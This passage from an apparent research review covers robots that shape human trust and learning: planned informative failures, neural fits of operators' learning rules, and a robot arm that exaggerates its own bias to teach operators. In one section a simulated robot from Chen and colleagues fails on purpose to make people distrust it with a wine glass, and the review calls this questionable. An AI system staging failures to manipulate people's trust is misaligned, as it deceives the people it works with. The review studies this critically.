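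The truth therefore lies somewhere between the two models in the table-clearing experiment. This doesn't justify the rival robot's model, however, because learning how much to trust a robot is different from learning how best to respond to it. A person who sees the blue bin fall may come to doubt that the arm can lift anything, yet still not know that emptying a bottle would help. The table-clearing researchers acknowledge that people may learn about other actions from seeing one, and suggest that later models include such links.

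When the arm stopped, the experimenter also told participants that it had failed because its motors had exceeded their torque limits, and briefly explained how torque depends on distance and force. The 73% figure therefore comes from people who heard an explanation as well as seeing the failure, and fewer might have learned from the failure alone.

In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Kwon, Huang and Dragan argue that when a robot simply fails, people often can't tell what it was trying to do or why it couldn't. They designed motions that show both. When a robot can't lift a cup, its gripper stays where it is, but the rest of the arm can still move. Their method searches for a motion in which the elbow, shoulder and base move as the gripper would have if the lift had worked. The robot grips the cup, then raises and lowers its elbow three times. People who watched videos of such attempts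 understood the goal and the obstacle better than people who saw the robot just repeat the failed action, and they were more willing to work with the robot in future. A table-clearing robot could use the same kind of motion to show that the far bottle is too heavy, without an experimenter having to explain.

### The price of failing

The payoff table counts objects in bins and leaves out any loss of confidence in the robot. Recent experiments suggest that a single failure lowers people's confidence, but that the loss is mostly recoverable. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot that had to put a bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The bet and rating together gave a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to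 5 (sure of the robot).

The score fell by 3.40 on average after the robot fumbled the bottle and by 2.46 after it froze while reaching for it. Picking up the wrong object lowered the score less, although the evidence for a difference between types of failure was weak. An arm that stops while straining at a bottle looks more like fumbling or freezing than like picking up the wrong object. But after two successful runs, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. Those whose first video had shown only a failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for those who had seen the robot succeed in every video, sometimes after a failure. One failure followed by two successes is also the most likely course of the table-clearing plan, so the comparison is close, except that these participants only watched the robot.

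A second failure may be more serious than the first. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025) reports that students in a small sample became less willing to give a robot more tasks after as few as two errors. The table-clearing robot fails again if the person hasn't learned from the first failure, so it would fail a second time with 10% of people if α were 0.9, and with 27% if α were 0.73.

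The advice to fail early may also conflict with keeping people's trust. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which early failures lowered trust far more than later ones. But in the trust model they fitted to their own data, people who trusted the robot more lost more trust when it failed, which would favour failing before trust has built up. Designers who wanted a robot to keep people's trust as well as clear the table would need to find out which effect was stronger.

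### Honest and staged failures

The robot that reaches for both bottles fails on purpose only in the sense that it chooses when to fail. It really can't lift the full one, so what the person learns from the failure is true. Nikolaidis and colleagues call such actions informative because their purpose is to teach.

Chen and colleagues' simulated robot is more questionable, because it fails with the bottles on purpose to make people wary of letting it handle the wine glass. It first reaches for the can to test how much the person trusts it, and fails on purpose only if the person doesn't step in. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximize trust. But if the person and the robot kept working together, the person might start taking bottles away from it even though it could handle them.

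### Telling people instead

An obvious alternative is to tell people to empty the bottle. The arm in Chen and colleagues' study couldn't speak, but many robots could display a message. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, a doctoral thesis, offers evidence from driving. In a simulator study, 51 people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead but can't handle every situation. Some received a correct description of the system, and others an idealized one that left out its problems. Everyone drove the same route three times over six weeks. Trust rose steadily among those who knew about the problems in advance, but it fell steadily and didn't recover among those who discovered them by surprise.

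A third group in the simulator was warned about problems that never occurred, and these problems tended to drop out of their mental model of the system. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the same on real roads. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a car with the system ten times in two months. They tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of these limits from time to time.

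Forgetting is a problem for the table-clearing model too, since it assumes that people never forget a row they have learned. That is reasonable over three rounds but may not be over months, partly because a person who always empties the bottle never sees the arm fail again and may eventually stop emptying it. It might work best to combine a warning before the first round, to avoid the surprise, with an occasional demonstration to keep the knowledge fresh, but none of these studies tested that combination.

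### A robot that already knows the answer

The plan depends on the robot having the true payoff table. The researchers justify this assumption by pointing to security games, a branch of game theory in which experts had specified the payoffs with good results. In the experiment, the researchers filled in the table themselves, including the collision with a green bin whose position the robot didn't know. A robot outside the laboratory would have to estimate its own limits. If it wrongly concluded that it couldn't lift a full bottle, people would learn to empty the bottle, and the robot would have no reason to try lifting a full one and discover its mistake.

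The planner also assumes that α is known and the same for every action. The researchers expect their theorems to hold if each row has its own α, but they haven't proved it. They also note that the right value depends on the task and the people, and most of their participants could work out what a torque limit meant for a bottle of water. In other tasks, Nikolaidis and colleagues don't assume a known value, and the robot estimates a person's willingness to adapt as they work together. In the table-clearing task, a planner that assumes 0.9 for someone whose real α is 0.5 will attempt both bottles and predict 7.56 objects. The actual average will be 5, one fewer than if the robot had stayed still.

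## Recovering a learning rule from what operators do

The treadmill and table-clearing robots used learning rules whose form the researchers had chosen in advance. A bad choice can cause serious problems, as it did for the rival table-clearing robot. Tian and colleagues tried to avoid this choice by recording people as they learned to steer an unfamiliar robot arm and fitting a neural network to the recordings. The network served as the learning rule, which the robot could then use to plan how to teach new operators.

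Nobody can record what an operator believes about an arm, so the researchers had no correct answers to train the network on and used the operators' commands instead. If the network tracks an operator's beliefs well, then given those beliefs, the action model should assign a high probability to the commands the operator gave.

### The likelihood problem

Each recording lists the arm's state x(t) and the operator's command u(t) at a series of moments. Let φ (the Greek letter phi) be the adjustable weights of the network and θ(0) the operator's internal model at the start. Fitting means choosing φ and θ(0) to maximize

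Σ log p(u(t) | x(t); θ(t))

summed over every moment of every recording, where the internal model changes according to

θ(t+1) = f_φ(θ(0), x(0), …, x(t+1), u(0), …, u(t))

Here p is the probability of a command under the action model. This method, called maximum likelihood estimation, picks the rule under which the observed commands were most probable. The rule takes the whole history as input, so it can represent someone who reacts only after several errors as well as someone who reacts to each one.

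Tian and colleagues give two reasons why this problem is intractable as it stands. The first is that every term in the sum requires predicting what a person with the internal model θ(t) would do, which means solving a planning problem from that person's point of view. The internal model changes at every moment, so a new planning problem has to be solved at each one, and each is slow to solve when states, commands and beliefs are all continuous.

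The second reason is that the solution to the planning problem usually has no formula to differentiate, which would be an obstacle even if solutions came instantly. Training has to search over all the network's weights, which is practical only if one can calculate how a small change in the weights would change the likelihood. The weights affect the operator's beliefs, and the beliefs affect the commands through the solution to the planning problem, so the calculation requires differentiating that solution.

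### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The researchers simplified the operator's planning problem until it did have a formula. They assumed that the operator pictures the arm as a linear system,

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

where x is the distance from the target, A is the share of the distance that remains if the operator does nothing, and B is the control gain, or how far one unit of command moves the arm. They also assumed that each step costs the operator

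Q·x² + R·u²

so that Q is how much the operator minds being off target and R is how much they mind the effort. (This Q is a weight, unlike the total expected reward Q(x, u; θ_H) in the action model.) When the arm moves in several dimensions, all four letters stand for matrices.

The internal model θ can be any part of this description. If the operator is learning the physics of the arm, θ is A and B. If their preferences are changing, θ is Q and R. If their goal is changing, θ is the point from which they measure x.

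Control engineers have known how to solve this kind of problem since the 1960s. If the operator acts as well as possible from now on, the total cost from distance x is P·x², where P solves the Riccati equation:

P = A²P − (ABP)²/(R + B²P) + Q

The best command is −K·x, with

K = ABP/(R + B²P)

A real operator won't always give the best command. To get an actual probability from the action model, one has to integrate over every possible command. With quadratic costs the integral has a known answer. The commands follow a bell curve centred on −K·x, with variance

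1 / (2·(R + B²P))

One equation now gives the probability of any command under any belief, which removes the first obstacle.

A lagging arm doesn't quite fit this description, because the direction of the lag depends on which side of the target the arm is on. Tian and colleagues handled this by treating the arm as linear at each moment, which they could do because the robot knew which target the operator was heading for. The approximation may be too crude in other settings, such as autonomous cars, which they say would need a method that doesn't rely on it.

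### A network and its gradients

The researchers modeled the learning rule with a transformer, a type of neural network that is good at predicting sequences. At each step, a smaller network compresses the arm's state, the operator's command and the arm's next state into a list of numbers. The transformer uses these lists to predict the operator's next internal model, which consists of four numbers for the robot arm. Its first predictions include an estimate of the operator's starting beliefs.

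Training changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that raises the likelihood. That direction is the product of the derivative of the likelihood with respect to the operator's belief and the derivative of the belief with respect to the weights. Standard software computes the belief derivative, but the likelihood derivative is harder because it involves P, which appears on both sides of the Riccati equation.

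East, Gallieri and colleagues had already solved this problem in *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (2020), where they trained controllers to imitate an expert. If A, B, Q or R changes slightly, P must change by exactly the amount needed to keep the equation true, and this condition gives the derivative of P in closed form. Tian and colleagues used this result directly to remove the second obstacle.

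### What a correction reveals

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a single dimension and A = Q = R = 1. The Riccati equation then reduces to

B²P² = 1 + B²P

An operator who believes that the gain is 1 has P = 1.618 and K = 0.618, so they apply a correction of 0.618 for each unit of error. An operator who believes that the gain is 0.5 has P = 2.562 and K = 0.781. The second operator pushes harder because they expect each push to have less effect.

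The equations can also be turned round to give the belief that goes with any correction:

B = 1/K − K

Each correction matches exactly one belief, so if an operator's corrections fall from 0.781 to 0.618 over a few minutes, the believed gain has risen from 0.5 to 1. The derivative the network needs is also simple here. When the believed gain B is near 1, raising it by 0.01 lowers the correction by about 0.0028.

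A single command is weak evidence, though. At an error of 1, the two operators' average commands differ by 0.16, while their individual commands have standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.55. At an error of 10, the averages differ by 1.6 but the standard deviations in this model stay the same, so commands given at large errors are much more informative.

A learner's beliefs change while the data are being collected, so one can't simply average over many commands, as one could if the beliefs were fixed. The learning rule helps because it links the beliefs at different moments, so every command in a recording provides evidence about the same set of network weights.

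### Beliefs or preferences

The calculation above assumes that Q and R are known. An operator who correctly believes that the gain is 1 but weights errors 2.78 times as heavily would correct 0.781 per unit of error, the same as one who believes that the gain is 0.5. Weighting effort 0.36 times as heavily instead would have the same effect.

| Operator | K | Standard deviation of commands |
|---|---|---|
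| Believes gain is 1 | 0.618 | 0.44 |
| Believes gain is 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.55 |
| Believes gain is 1, error weight 2.78 | 0.781 | 0.33 |
| Believes gain is 1, effort weight 0.36 | 0.781 | 0.55 |

The operator who cares more about errors gives less scattered commands, which could in principle identify them, but only if the action model assumes the right amount of noise in people's choices. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring what travellers want from the routes they take, notes that rescaling all of a person's rewards can look the same as changing the amount of noise in their choices. If the operator in the third row is also somewhat noisier, the third row becomes identical to the second.

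The operator in the last row can't be told apart from the operator with the wrong belief. Their commands have the same average and the same scatter at every distance from the target, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. With A = Q = 1, for every belief about the gain there is an effort weight that has exactly the same effect on the commands.

An operator may know from the start that the gain is 1 but get tired, so that their effort weight rises from 0.36 to 1. Their corrections then fall from 0.781 to 0.618, just as they would if the operator had been learning that the gain was 1 and not 0.5. A robot that tracks learning and assumes fixed preferences would record a successful lesson, even though the operator had learned nothing and needed a rest.

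Economists and computer scientists have faced the same difficulty for decades, because many reward functions can explain the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which surveys how both fields infer preferences from behaviour, counts this among their shared foundational problems. According to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to solve it in general. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) relies on that result and recommends collecting behaviour on some tasks where the rewards are already known.

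Before Tian and colleagues, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred what players of a spacecraft-landing game believed about its controls, assuming that these beliefs didn't change. They found that several sets of beliefs could explain the same actions equally well, even when the rewards were known. With only one task, for instance, any actions make sense if the player believes that every action leads to the best possible outcome. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with the same controls, and also tried restricting the possible beliefs to ones that resembled the real dynamics.

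A second task would also distinguish the two operators in the table who otherwise look the same. Suppose both now steer near a full glass, which makes errors matter four times as much. The one who believes the gain is 0.5 will correct 1.24 per unit of error, and the one who minds effort less will correct 0.92. As errors matter more, each tries to cancel the whole error with a single push, and the size of that push depends almost entirely on the gain they believe in. The method requires knowing how much the stakes have changed.

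Tian and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by assumption. They fixed the operators' preferences when the operators were learning physics, and they gave simulated operators a correct understanding of the physics when the operators' preferences or goals were changing. The lag is also easier to identify than the gain. An operator who has learned about the lag adds a push of fixed size against the drift, regardless of the distance to the target, whereas a change in Q or R only makes all corrections larger or smaller.

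How far ahead people plan creates a similar problem. An operator who knows that the gain is 1, but considers only the effort now and the error at the next step, corrects 0.5 per unit of error. The formula above would give a believed gain of 1.5, and the robot would start teaching someone whose beliefs were already correct. Short-sightedness, which Tian and colleagues warn about, shifts the estimate in this example by half of the true value.

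### Simulated learners

The researchers first tested the method on simulated operators, whose beliefs they could look up. In one environment, the lagging arm, the operator was learning the gain in each direction and the size of the lag. In the other, the operator had to keep a spacecraft upright without knowing how strongly its engines would turn it.

They simulated two kinds of learner. The gradient learner changes their belief a little after each step, in the direction that makes the executed command look more probable:

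θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η·∇p(u | x; θ(t))

where η (eta) sets the size of the change and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the belief. The threshold learner follows the same rule but ignores any experience for which the gradient is too small. This is a harder rule to recover, because the learner jumps between learning and not learning at all.

For each environment, the researchers generated 50 demonstrations with random starting positions. The arm executed an equal mixture of the operator's command and a random command from the robot, which gave the simulated operators a wide range of experiences. Over 50 passes through the data, the likelihood of the operators' commands rose and the error in the predicted beliefs fell, in both environments and for both learners. A robot that planned with the fitted rule taught these learners about as well as one with the true rule.

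With real people, only the likelihood is available, so it is useful that a better likelihood went together with better estimates of belief in simulation. This may not hold when the action model is wrong. The simulated operators chose their commands by the same formula that the fitting method assumed, and the method was given their preferences, so it couldn't confuse beliefs with preferences.

Both learners are also rather unusual in that they look at the command the arm executed and move towards a belief that would make that command sensible, much as an apprentice might work out what an expert knows by watching the expert's hands. The operator with the lagging arm in the earlier example instead compared where the arm went with where they expected it to go. The network also receives the arm's next state, so it could represent a learner who corrects prediction errors in this way, but these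 tests don't show that it would recover one.

### Twelve operators

For the real arm, the researchers recruited 12 people from a university campus, aged 18 to 34 and all with technical backgrounds. The participants pointed with an index finger in front of a webcam to steer the arm between four targets on a table. They first got used to the gestures with the arm behaving normally, then learned to control a version that the researchers had biased in software along one of two directions. The researchers fitted one learning rule to everyone's data.

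This is a small amount of data for a transformer. In the later teaching study, participants gave three demonstrations of about a minute for each version of the arm. If the 12 practised for a similar time, the recordings would total roughly an hour. Tian and colleagues say that neural networks need abundant data, and that the rule may fail for people unlike those it was fitted to.

The operators also practised without any help from the robot. Random robot commands had covered a broad range of experiences in the simulations, but the 12 people experienced only the arm's actual bias. The robot later used the rule to predict how people would react to an exaggerated bias, which nobody in the data had experienced. This extrapolation is a weak point of the design, but it was probably good enough for this arm, since real operators controlled it better after being taught this way.

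### Learning rules in mice and people

Neuroscientists also try to recover learning rules from behaviour, with far more data. In a standard experiment, a mouse sees a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to report the side, with a drink as the reward. *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2020) described each mouse by two changing weights, one for how strongly it responds to the pattern and one for how much it favours a side. It split every change in these weights into learning and noise.

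For the learning part they tried versions of REINFORCE, a standard rule in machine learning. For a choice that the mouse made with probability p, each weight changes by

α·(r − β)·(1 − p)·(±x)

where α is the learning rate, r is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error, x is the input that the weight applies to and the sign depends on the side chosen. The number β is a baseline against which the mouse measures its reward. With β = 0, it learns only from its successes.

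In 13 mice with 6,000 choices each, the version with one learning rate and no baseline accounted for an average of 30% of the changes in the weights. The version with a separate learning rate and baseline for each weight accounted for 92%. Oddly, many of the fitted baselines were negative. If β is −0.2, an error counts as a reward of 0.2, so the mouse becomes slightly more likely to repeat it.

Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, again found negative baselines when they fitted a learning rule to each of 31 mice. They also checked the behaviour directly, and the mice did perform worse after errors. Most mice learned one side faster than the other, and their learning rates drifted over the weeks of training. Someone who assumed that a learner always moves towards the truth at a constant rate would have missed all of this.

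These methods still start from a formula for the learning rule. In simulations, Ashwood and colleagues could separate learning from noise only when they had chosen the right family of rules. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) replaces the formula with a neural network but keeps a fixed model of how the mouse chooses, which makes its method the closest parallel to Tian and colleagues'. On simulated mice that learned by REINFORCE, the network recovered the main features of the rule, and its errors shrank with more data.

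The network predicted the choices of real mice left out of the fitting better than REINFORCE did, and a version with memory did better still. The total gain in log-likelihood was only about 1%, but it was statistically significant. The version with memory also showed that the mice learned more from a trial after a run of rewards, which a rule based only on the latest trial can't express.

Three of Liu and colleagues' checks are relevant to the robot arm. When they fitted the same data from different random starting points, the likelihood was nearly the same each time, but the learning rules differed somewhat while sharing their main features. When the simulated mice made decisions in ways the fixed choice model didn't allow for, the method performed significantly worse. And when they pooled simulated animals that learned by different rules, the network recovered a rule in between. A rule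 fitted to 12 operators together could likewise describe an average learner who resembles none of them.

The weights in the mouse studies describe what the animal does, so researchers don't have to decide whether a mouse turns the wheel because of what it believes or what it wants. Such weights would be enough for a robot that only needed to predict or steer people's behaviour. But a robot that is supposed to give people an accurate understanding of the arm needs to estimate what they believe about it.

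### How much data it takes

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how much data a flexible model needs. The researchers fitted recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the past, to animals and people choosing between options whose rewards kept changing. The networks were small enough to inspect, often with only one to four units. When the researchers simulated learners with known strategies, the best network predicted choices as well as the model that had generated them, and had the same number of changing variables.

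Networks fitted to one animal at a time needed between 500 and 3,000 choices to outperform conventional models with a handful of parameters, and did worse than those models with less data. The researchers reduced this requirement by first training a large "teacher" network on data from all the subjects, labeled by individual, and then training a tiny network to match the teacher's predicted probabilities for one individual. For a typical mouse in one of the harder tasks, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

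| Study | Learners | Choices per learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 13 mice | 6,000 |
| Geadah and Pillow | 31 mice | 12,708 (median) |
| Ji-An and colleagues | 1,010, 918 and 1,961 people in three tasks | 150 to 200 |

The small number of choices per person in the last row was enough because the teacher could draw on about a thousand people or more in each task, far more than twelve operators. The comparison slightly understates the robot arm data, since a mouse's choice of left or right carries at most one bit of information, while an operator sends a stream of commands with a direction and a size. But successive commands from the same person are closely related, and each operator gets to know the arm only once.

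Tian and colleagues suggest starting from a model trained on many people and adapting it to each new operator, which is close to what the teacher network does. But an operator may learn most of what there is to know about an arm within a few minutes, before the robot has received enough commands to fit a personal rule. The treadmill researchers had only three coefficients to fit, and they could watch the same walker adapt several times by switching the force off and on again. An operator who has learned that an arm drifts to one side is unlikely to forget it, so that learning is hard to observe more than once.

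## Teaching an operator by exaggerating the robot's flaw

The fitted learning rule lets a robot predict what an operator will believe after each movement of the arm. Tian and colleagues used these predictions to plan pushes that would teach people about the arm's bias. In their user study, the robot began by making the bias look worse than it was, and people gave better commands than when they practised without its help. It is harder to tell whether they also understood the arm better.

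### What the robot plans for

As in the first section, the planner's state combines the arm's physical situation with the operator's internal model. At each step, the robot mixes the operator's command with its own in equal parts,

u = 0.5·u_R + 0.5·u_H

where u_H is the operator's command, u_R is the robot's and u is the one the arm carries out. The robot's reward for the step is

r = −‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

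where θ_H is the operator's internal model and θ* is the true description of the arm. The first term penalizes the operator's error, and the second penalizes the robot for changing the operator's command. The robot earns nothing for reaching the targets, so it will let the arm go astray if the operator learns enough from it.

In the simulated version of the task, the lag takes 0.15 off every command towards the target along one axis. If an operator knows everything else about the arm but thinks there is no lag, their error gives the robot a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225 per step. To make the lag look twice as large, the robot has to take another 0.15 off the command, which adds the same penalty. Doubling the apparent lag for one step is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces later penalties by more than 0.0225. Because the robot's and operator's commands are mixed equally, the robot's command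 has to differ from the operator's by 0.30 to take off the extra 0.15.

Tian and colleagues used proximal policy optimization to train the robot's policy. This reinforcement learning method adjusts a policy in small steps towards actions that have earned more reward. They trained the policy on transitions generated by the physics, the action model and the fitted learning rule before using it with real operators. The learning rule is a neural network, so no formula gives the best plan. An exact solution would have to cover too many combinations of arm positions and beliefs, and a planner that recalculated a short plan at every step would have to look less far ahead to run fast enough.

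### How much to exaggerate

The one-number learner from the first section shows what kind of plan this reward favours. That learner closes 20% of the gap between the lag they expect and the lag they see. Let e be the gap between the true lag and the operator's belief, and d the extra lag the robot adds, both as shares of the true lag. Then

e(next) = 0.8·e − 0.2·d

and each step costs e² + d². This has the same form as the operator's own planning problem in the previous section, so the Riccati equation solves it too. The best plan is d = 0.35·e, which means that the robot should exaggerate the lag by about a third of whatever the operator still has to learn.

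| Observations so far | Gap without teaching | Gap with teaching | Lag the robot shows next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.02 |

The exaggeration fades as the operator learns, so nobody has to program a stopping time. The penalty summed over all steps falls by a modest 13%. The size of the first push depends heavily on how the designer weighs the two penalties. If the penalty for intervening were a tenth as large, the best plan would start by showing a lag 2.6 times the real one. Tian and colleagues weighted the two penalties equally, but one is in units of the internal model and the other in units of the command, so equal weights have no special meaning.

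### Simulated operators

The researchers tested the planner on the gradient and threshold learners from the previous section, with both the lagging arm and the lunar lander.

The experiment compared the teaching robot with three alternatives: a robot that never intervened, a robot that perturbed the operator's commands at random, and an "oracle" that planned with the simulated operator's true learning rule. The random robot is a useful comparison because any perturbation gives the operator more varied experience, which might itself speed up learning. The teaching robot corrected the operators' internal models significantly faster than the random robot or no intervention, and did about as well as the oracle.

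These simulated operators, however, learn most from a push in the opposite direction to the one in the table. They learn from the executed command, so the robot teaches them about the lag by executing a command that overcompensates for it. The learner in the table judges by where the arm ends up, so the robot has to hold the arm back. A robot that assumed the wrong learning rule would push the wrong way and slow the learning it was trying to speed up.

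In three of the four combinations of environment and learner, the robot stopped intervening once the operator's internal model was accurate enough. The exception was the threshold learner on the arm. Tian and colleagues explain that this learner ignores weak evidence, so the robot had to keep intervening to maximize its reward.

To see why, suppose the operator is the one-number learner but ignores any surprise smaller than 30% of the true lag. Without exaggeration, the gap shrinks to 26% after six observations and then stays there, because the remaining surprise is below the threshold. The robot can restart the learning by adding about 4% to the lag, which brings the gap down to 20%. The next exaggeration has to add about 10%, and the ones after that 16% and 22%. The robot has to exaggerate more as the operator gets closer to the truth, which is the reverse of the fading plan above.

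This example doesn't explain why the robot could stop with the threshold learner on the lander, and Tian and colleagues don't say. One possible reason is that the arm's operator had more to learn than the lander's, which made small errors more likely to persist.

### Ten operators and a real arm

For the user study, the researchers recruited 10 new people from the same campus community, who were again young and had technical backgrounds. They did the same task as in the practice recordings, steering a biased seven-joint Kinova Jaco arm around the four targets, which formed a diamond.

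Each person worked with both a teaching robot and one that just followed their commands, in an order that varied between people. The two robots had different biases, so that learning about one wouldn't directly help with the other. Before working with each robot, people practised with an unbiased arm to reset their expectations. They then did three runs of about a minute each.

As a proxy for the operator's internal model, the researchers calculated the squared distance between the command the operator gave and the best command for someone who knew the arm's true dynamics. By this measure, people did significantly better with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001).

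Operators who received no teaching wove around the desired path throughout. When the robot taught, the arm first swung further off course than its real bias would have taken it, but people later followed the path more closely than untaught operators did at a similar point. In one participant's run, which the paper plots in detail, the arm's motion differed from the operator's commands at first and later came to match them, which is consistent with the robot gradually reducing its exaggeration.

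The main result, that commands were better on average over the whole interaction, differs slightly from the researchers' hypothesis that people would become good operators sooner. If teaching speeds up learning, its advantage should also change between the first half and the second, but the evidence for such a change was only marginal (p = 0.098). The reported analysis also includes a random effect for the direction of the bias but doesn't mention one for the participant. Each person contributed data to both conditions, so those measurements weren't independent, and the p-value may be somewhat off.

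Teaching had no significant effect on how participants rated their own performance (p = 0.689) or their understanding of the robot's physical properties (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the interactions were too short for people to notice a difference. With 10 participants, the survey could also have missed a small effect.

Another possibility is that people can't easily judge their progress while a machine is interfering with their commands. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, taught people to drive a simulated race car by sharing the controls with them. One participant struggled a lot during the coaching and didn't feel any better at steering, but once the coaching ended, was sure of having improved. Tian and colleagues' participants had no period without the robot in which to notice a change.

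### Better commands and better beliefs

An operator can give better commands without having learned that the arm lags. *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation* (2020) raises the same problem for people reaching against a force, who may have learned to make smoother corrections or stiffened their arms without changing their internal model of the force. The researchers therefore looked for after-effects, errors people make because they still expect a force that has gone. When people reached through a point two-thirds of the way along, the rest of the movement veered in a way that mirrored the earlier force.

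*Success-efficient/failure-safe strategy for hierarchical reinforcement motor learning* (2025) applies the same test to people who had learned to stand up despite a disturbance. When the disturbance was unexpectedly absent, none of them managed to stand up. The treadmill researchers used a similar test when they removed the upward force without warning.

Because the robot arm's bias was only software, the researchers could easily have switched it off without warning to test what operators had learned. An operator who had learned about the bias would have kept pushing against it. The size of that push would have shown how large the operator believed the bias was, and whether the exaggeration had taught them to expect too much. Tian and colleagues don't report such a test.

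They also don't report any test after the teaching ended. The robot kept its half share of the command throughout, though it could choose to agree with the operator. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Racing Coach*, show that performance with assistance can be a poor guide to performance without it. They trained 48 people to steer a simulated race car and tested them without help after a ten-minute break. People who trained with full assistance scored about 95 out of 100 by the end of training but only 63 in the test. People whose assistance faded according to their performance scored 87 in the test, and those who practised alone scored 68.

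The robot-arm study is less exposed to this problem because it measured what operators commanded rather than where the arm went. But an operator's commands during teaching are still partly a response to the robot's pushes. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) shows that when a person and a machine adapt to each other, an established method of analysis recovers how the pair changes together but can't, in general, isolate how the person adapts. Tian and colleagues avoided this difficulty when fitting their learning rule by using practice data from people working without the robot's help. The difficulty still applies to explaining why people did better with the teaching robot.

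The human study also didn't compare the planned exaggeration with a random or fixed one. The benefit may have come from the planning, or people may learn faster from any arm that shows a larger bias at first. Doubling the bias for the first ten seconds would have been simpler than using a transformer and a reinforcement learner, but nobody knows whether it would have taught people as much.

The robot used one average learning rule for everyone. Suppose it follows the plan in the table on a fixed schedule, assuming the operator closes 20% of the gap after each observation, but the operator actually closes half. After four observations, this operator would overestimate the lag by 11%, whereas without teaching they would have underestimated it by only 6%. Tian and colleagues' robot kept re-estimating the operator's beliefs and might have corrected some of this error, but it made those estimates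 with the same average rule. The participants also came from the same narrow group as the people who had provided the practice data, so the study doesn't show how well the rule would work for older people or people with less technical experience.

### Planned teaching in 2025 and 2026

Studies of more recent systems have tested how people perform on their own after the lesson. These systems mostly teach a difficult skill, such as racing, rather than correct a mistaken belief about a machine, and none of those described here exaggerates a flaw.

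Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for people flying a simulated racing drone. Like Tian and colleagues, they made the learner part of the planner's state, blended the coach's commands with the learner's, and trained the policy by proximal policy optimization on simulated learners. But their coach tracks skill as a single number from 0 to 1, and its reward is the increase in that number. It can also vary its share of control from moment to moment, separately for each of the learner's two controls.

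The researchers wrote the learning rule by hand rather than fitting it to data from people. In their simulation, beginners improve mostly through success, while more skilled learners learn more from their mistakes. The coach can therefore teach more by letting a learner fail at the right time. They varied the learning probabilities at random during training so that the coach would work for people who learn at different speeds.

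Thirty-three people, mostly complete beginners, were each assigned to one of three coaches. Each flew two laps alone, 15 laps with the coach over about 40 minutes, and two more laps alone.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with a model of the learner | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Fades its help by a fixed rule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Intervenes as little as possible | 6.2% | 1.11 |

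Only the first group improved significantly on both measures, but the differences between the first coach and the other two weren't statistically significant, with p-values from 0.09 to 0.16. The unassisted laps are good evidence that people learned to fly better without help, but the evidence that planning was the reason is weaker.

*Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning*, by Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), describes a program that is closer to the robot arm in what it tracks. Participants wore a glove that measured 20 finger-joint angles, and a fixed formula turned their finger movements into cursor movements. They had to learn by practice how to steer the cursor. As they played, the program estimated each person's internal model of the formula, simulated how that model would change after different sequences of targets, and used this to choose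 the next target. In a study with 36 people, this sped up learning by about 23% compared with random targets and 17% compared with a rule that picked whatever the person was doing worst.

This program teaches by choosing what people practise and never interferes with their movements, so what they learn about the cursor is always true. But the best plan sometimes alternated between the same two targets, which people in pilot tests found monotonous and tiring, so the researchers added some randomness.

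In *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026), the same group used short vibrations on a fingertip to suggest moving that finger more. They treated skill as a hidden state because a person can score well for a while with a bad habit that will hold them back later. The same problem arises when an operator's commands are used as a proxy for understanding. Among 30 people, those who received the planned vibrations improved their accuracy and efficiency faster than those who received none or whose vibrations followed a simpler rule.

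*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids modelling how people learn. It cites Tian and colleagues' work as an example of strong assumptions about the learner, in particular linear dynamics and quadratic costs, although those assumptions concern how operators choose commands, and the learning rule is flexible. The planner in *Proximal State Nudging* estimates how much better a person would do with assistance, starting from each situation, and steers them towards the situations where it would help most. The idea is that people have little to learn where the task is already easy for them or too hard even with help.

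They tested this with 30 people on a simulated race track and 30 on parallel parking. On the track, people who had trained with the planner improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as people who had trained with ordinary blended control. People who had practised alone improved even more, but they crashed more than twice as often during practice and drove less smoothly afterwards.

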